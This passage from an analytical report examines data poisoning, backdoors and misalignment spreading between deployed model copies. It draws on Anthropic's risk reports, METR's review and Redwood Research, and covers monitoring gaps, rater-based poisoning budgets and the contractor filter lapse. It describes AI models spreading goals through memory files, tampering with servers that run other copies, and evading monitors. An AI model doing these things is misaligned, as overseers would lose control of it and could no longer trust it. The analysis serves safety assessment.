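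In the February report, Anthropic did not expect large amounts of undetectably subtle poison to cause acute harm, because ordinary training on clean data would probably outweigh it. Graf and colleagues' finding that larger models lost most of an untriggered bias during clean fine-tuning fits this argument. But the argument deserves more scepticism because it fits less well with backdoors, which clean data can counteract only if they include the situation that triggers the backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean text gave no protection against a fixed number of poisoned documents, and Hu and colleagues' command persisted through clean post-training.

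METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a closely related document from the same month. METR mostly agreed that this pathway contributed little risk from Claude Opus 4.6, but found significant problems in the reasoning. Anthropic's argument relied on its tests of the model's motives. METR thought these tests were too insensitive to give strong assurance, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested. METR also called the claim about competing with clean data unexplained and not obviously true, but dropped this objection after Anthropic revised the report in March.

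Another reason METR agreed overall that the risk was very low was that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about most of the pathways, but weak evidence about poisoned data, whose effects would first appear in a later model.

The review's independence was limited because Anthropic could veto its publication, although the only change Anthropic required was a vaguer description of how training had changed between two models. METR hoped to limit such control to redactions in future.

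### Corruption that spreads after release

The February and Mythos Preview reports are marked "named" for memory because Anthropic considers how a plan or a bad disposition might pass from one session of a model to another. According to METR, Anthropic argued in February that messages and code travel between sessions as plain text, which monitors and employees can read. METR replied that text can look harmless to people and still cause misalignment, and that it could affect the monitoring model in the same way. The Phantom Transfer attack is an example of this general problem, though it worked through training rather than a shared file.

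Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* makes the fullest case for taking corruption during deployment seriously. A model might pass every test before release, then adopt a dangerous goal in a rare situation that arises only in real use. One copy could spread that goal to others by altering memory files, system prompts or requests to the model. It could also tamper with the servers that run the other copies, for instance to add a pattern to those copies' activations. In future systems that learn on the job, the goal might also spread through weight updates. As an example of milder spread, the post cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, where it could read its own earlier posts and other people's reactions.

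Redwood Research thinks this could happen in less capable models than deception during training could, because a model that acquires the goal after release never has to hide it from the auditors. The post includes no experiment. In the memory experiments described earlier, the researchers planted the false notes themselves and did not test whether a model would start to spread a goal of its own.

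Among the company documents that Redwood Research examined, only Anthropic's Mythos Preview report discussed this kind of spread for a particular model, and it did not use that analysis in its overall conclusions. System cards for Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not discuss it, and neither did Meta's otherwise more thorough report on Muse Spark. Google DeepMind acknowledges a related worry about "goal drift" in its general research agenda.

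Anthropic's main reassurance was that Mythos Preview is not good enough at long, stealthy plans. Redwood Research agreed but expected that to change soon, and rejected two arguments that could replace it. The first is that earlier models never spread misalignment, but this becomes weaker evidence as models become more capable. The second is that a model would probably make its first attempt at a bad moment and get caught, but a model that sees no good opportunity may wait for one.

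Wren's developer can test part of this without settling the argument. The memory test with harmless planted notes already measures how far a note spreads. If several copies of Wren share a code repository or message board, the developer can also plant notes there and count how many copies act on them.

### The contractors whom the February report left out

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report, which corrected the February one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains why. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would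 have flagged dangerous conversations for review. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

The failure was a lack of misuse filters, not poisoning. The Next Web reports no false ratings or altered model. Anthropic later searched the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

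The case still bears on integrity because these platforms collect feedback from raters whom an attacker might bribe or impersonate. Outside vendors vetted the raters, and Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of those vendors. Anthropic overlooked these 50,000 people as a route to misuse and may have overlooked them as a route to corruption too, though the admission doesn't establish that.

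How much such a person could achieve depends on the size of the dataset. The average contractor produced about 2,700 exchanges. If all 133 million went into one set of comparisons, an attacker who needed to poison 5% of it, as Rando and Tramèr did, would have to control the entire output of 2,500 average contractors. But a developer doesn't train on everything at once. Poisoning 5% of a specialised set of 20,000 comparisons about refusing dangerous requests would take only 1,000 false ones, which one contractor could supply. For Wren, the relevant measure is therefore the share of the smallest important dataset that a single rater can contribute.

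The August report also contains evidence about data controls. Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft, and the model pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called these criticisms fair. The failures were accidental, and the company knew exactly which data it wanted to exclude, so excluding poison that an attacker has disguised should be harder.

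### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must take measures against attempts to manipulate the training data ("data poisoning") or the pretrained components they build on ("model poisoning"). Model poisoning would cover a checkpoint from a dishonest publisher. For systems that keep learning after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. That rule suits accidents such as GPT-4o's flattery better than coordinated voting by users.

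Article 15 doesn't specify an attacker, a budget or a number of tries, so developers can't use it to judge when a defence is good enough. Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. High-risk uses include hiring, education and critical infrastructure, but not general-purpose coding, so Article 15 normally wouldn't apply to Wren. It might apply to a customer who builds a hiring tool on Wren.

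### Is integrity neglected?

Banerjee and Aarne think that AI integrity gets too little attention. The coverage table largely supports this for safety proposals, but it is hard to accept for attack research, since the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed are only part of that work. Researchers have measured many ways of corrupting a model, but companies make little public use of the results. In the February report's account of data poisoning, for example, Anthropic refers to one line of research on harmful training data and gives no measured detection rate for its own filters.

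A safety argument may leave integrity out because it has to stop somewhere, and it is convenient to assume that the laboratory is secure. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which METR reviewed, excludes threats in which deliberate harm by people plays a central part. The analysis therefore covers Claude poisoning its own training data, but not an employee bribing a colleague to poison it. Anthropic excludes such attacks even though, according to NDTV (2026), it expects backdoors from intentional poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

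The assumption also fails to cover attacks that involve no break-in. Someone who publishes web pages can poison a model from outside a perfectly secure laboratory. Anthropic's own plans suggest that the assumption is not yet safe within the laboratory either. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to aim for central logs of all critical AI development. AI models would search these logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training data that conflict with the company's published principles. The logs resemble the record of training data in Forethought's Plan A. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, thinks the company is not close to completing the full set of measures that includes these logs.

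Another reason is that other risks seem larger. The August report separates misalignment that emerges naturally from misalignment that a person or an AI engineers on purpose, including through data poisoning. Anthropic judges the risk from engineered misalignment to be low, so the rest of its analysis covers only the natural kind. It argues partly that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Thezvi would also guess that the risk is low but doesn't think this is obvious. Thezvi objects that the motive matters less than Anthropic suggests, because someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose, such as profit, and cause something far worse.

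A more basic problem with ranking poisoning below natural misalignment is that the evidence about natural misalignment assumes sound data. One of Anthropic's main arguments for trusting a new model is that the company trained it in much the same way as predecessors that behaved well. The *Sabotage Risk Report* concedes that data poisoning could substantially change a model's motives even if its abilities and the training methods stayed the same, and that Anthropic can't definitively rule this out. Any test in which one AI model grades another also depends on sound data. If someone has poisoned the grader, a low estimate of natural misalignment may be wrong.

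Monitoring can catch some data poisoning, since an attacker who uses an AI model to insert poison leaves traces in the model's sessions. Thezvi reports that by August, one of Anthropic's monitors covered a quarter of the potentially high-impact actions in its most common coding tools. If poisoning a dataset took ten such actions, the monitor would have a 94% chance of sampling at least one. But it would also have to recognise the action as harmful, and in two cases a second stage meant to remove false alarms discarded most of the true alarms. Thezvi doubts that Anthropic would always notice. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and the company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

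The remaining reason is that models are not yet capable enough for corruption to cause a catastrophe. Banerjee and Aarne accepted this for sophisticated secret loyalties. The argument is sound for plots that the model has to carry out over months, and Redwood Research accepted a version of it for Mythos Preview. It doesn't apply to simple backdoors, because a model with 4 billion parameters was capable enough to run an attacker's command, and the harm from that attack depends on what the victim's computer can access.

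The argument also weakens with time, because poison planted today can reach a more capable model later, for instance through web archives. Anthropic notes that the poison would also have to survive better future audits, but considers this only a weak reason for confidence. Models are also gaining the access that the more ambitious attacks require. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems. If Wren's developer starts recording the sources of Wren's training data only once Wren is capable enough to be dangerous, the records will miss the data that gave Wren those capabilities.
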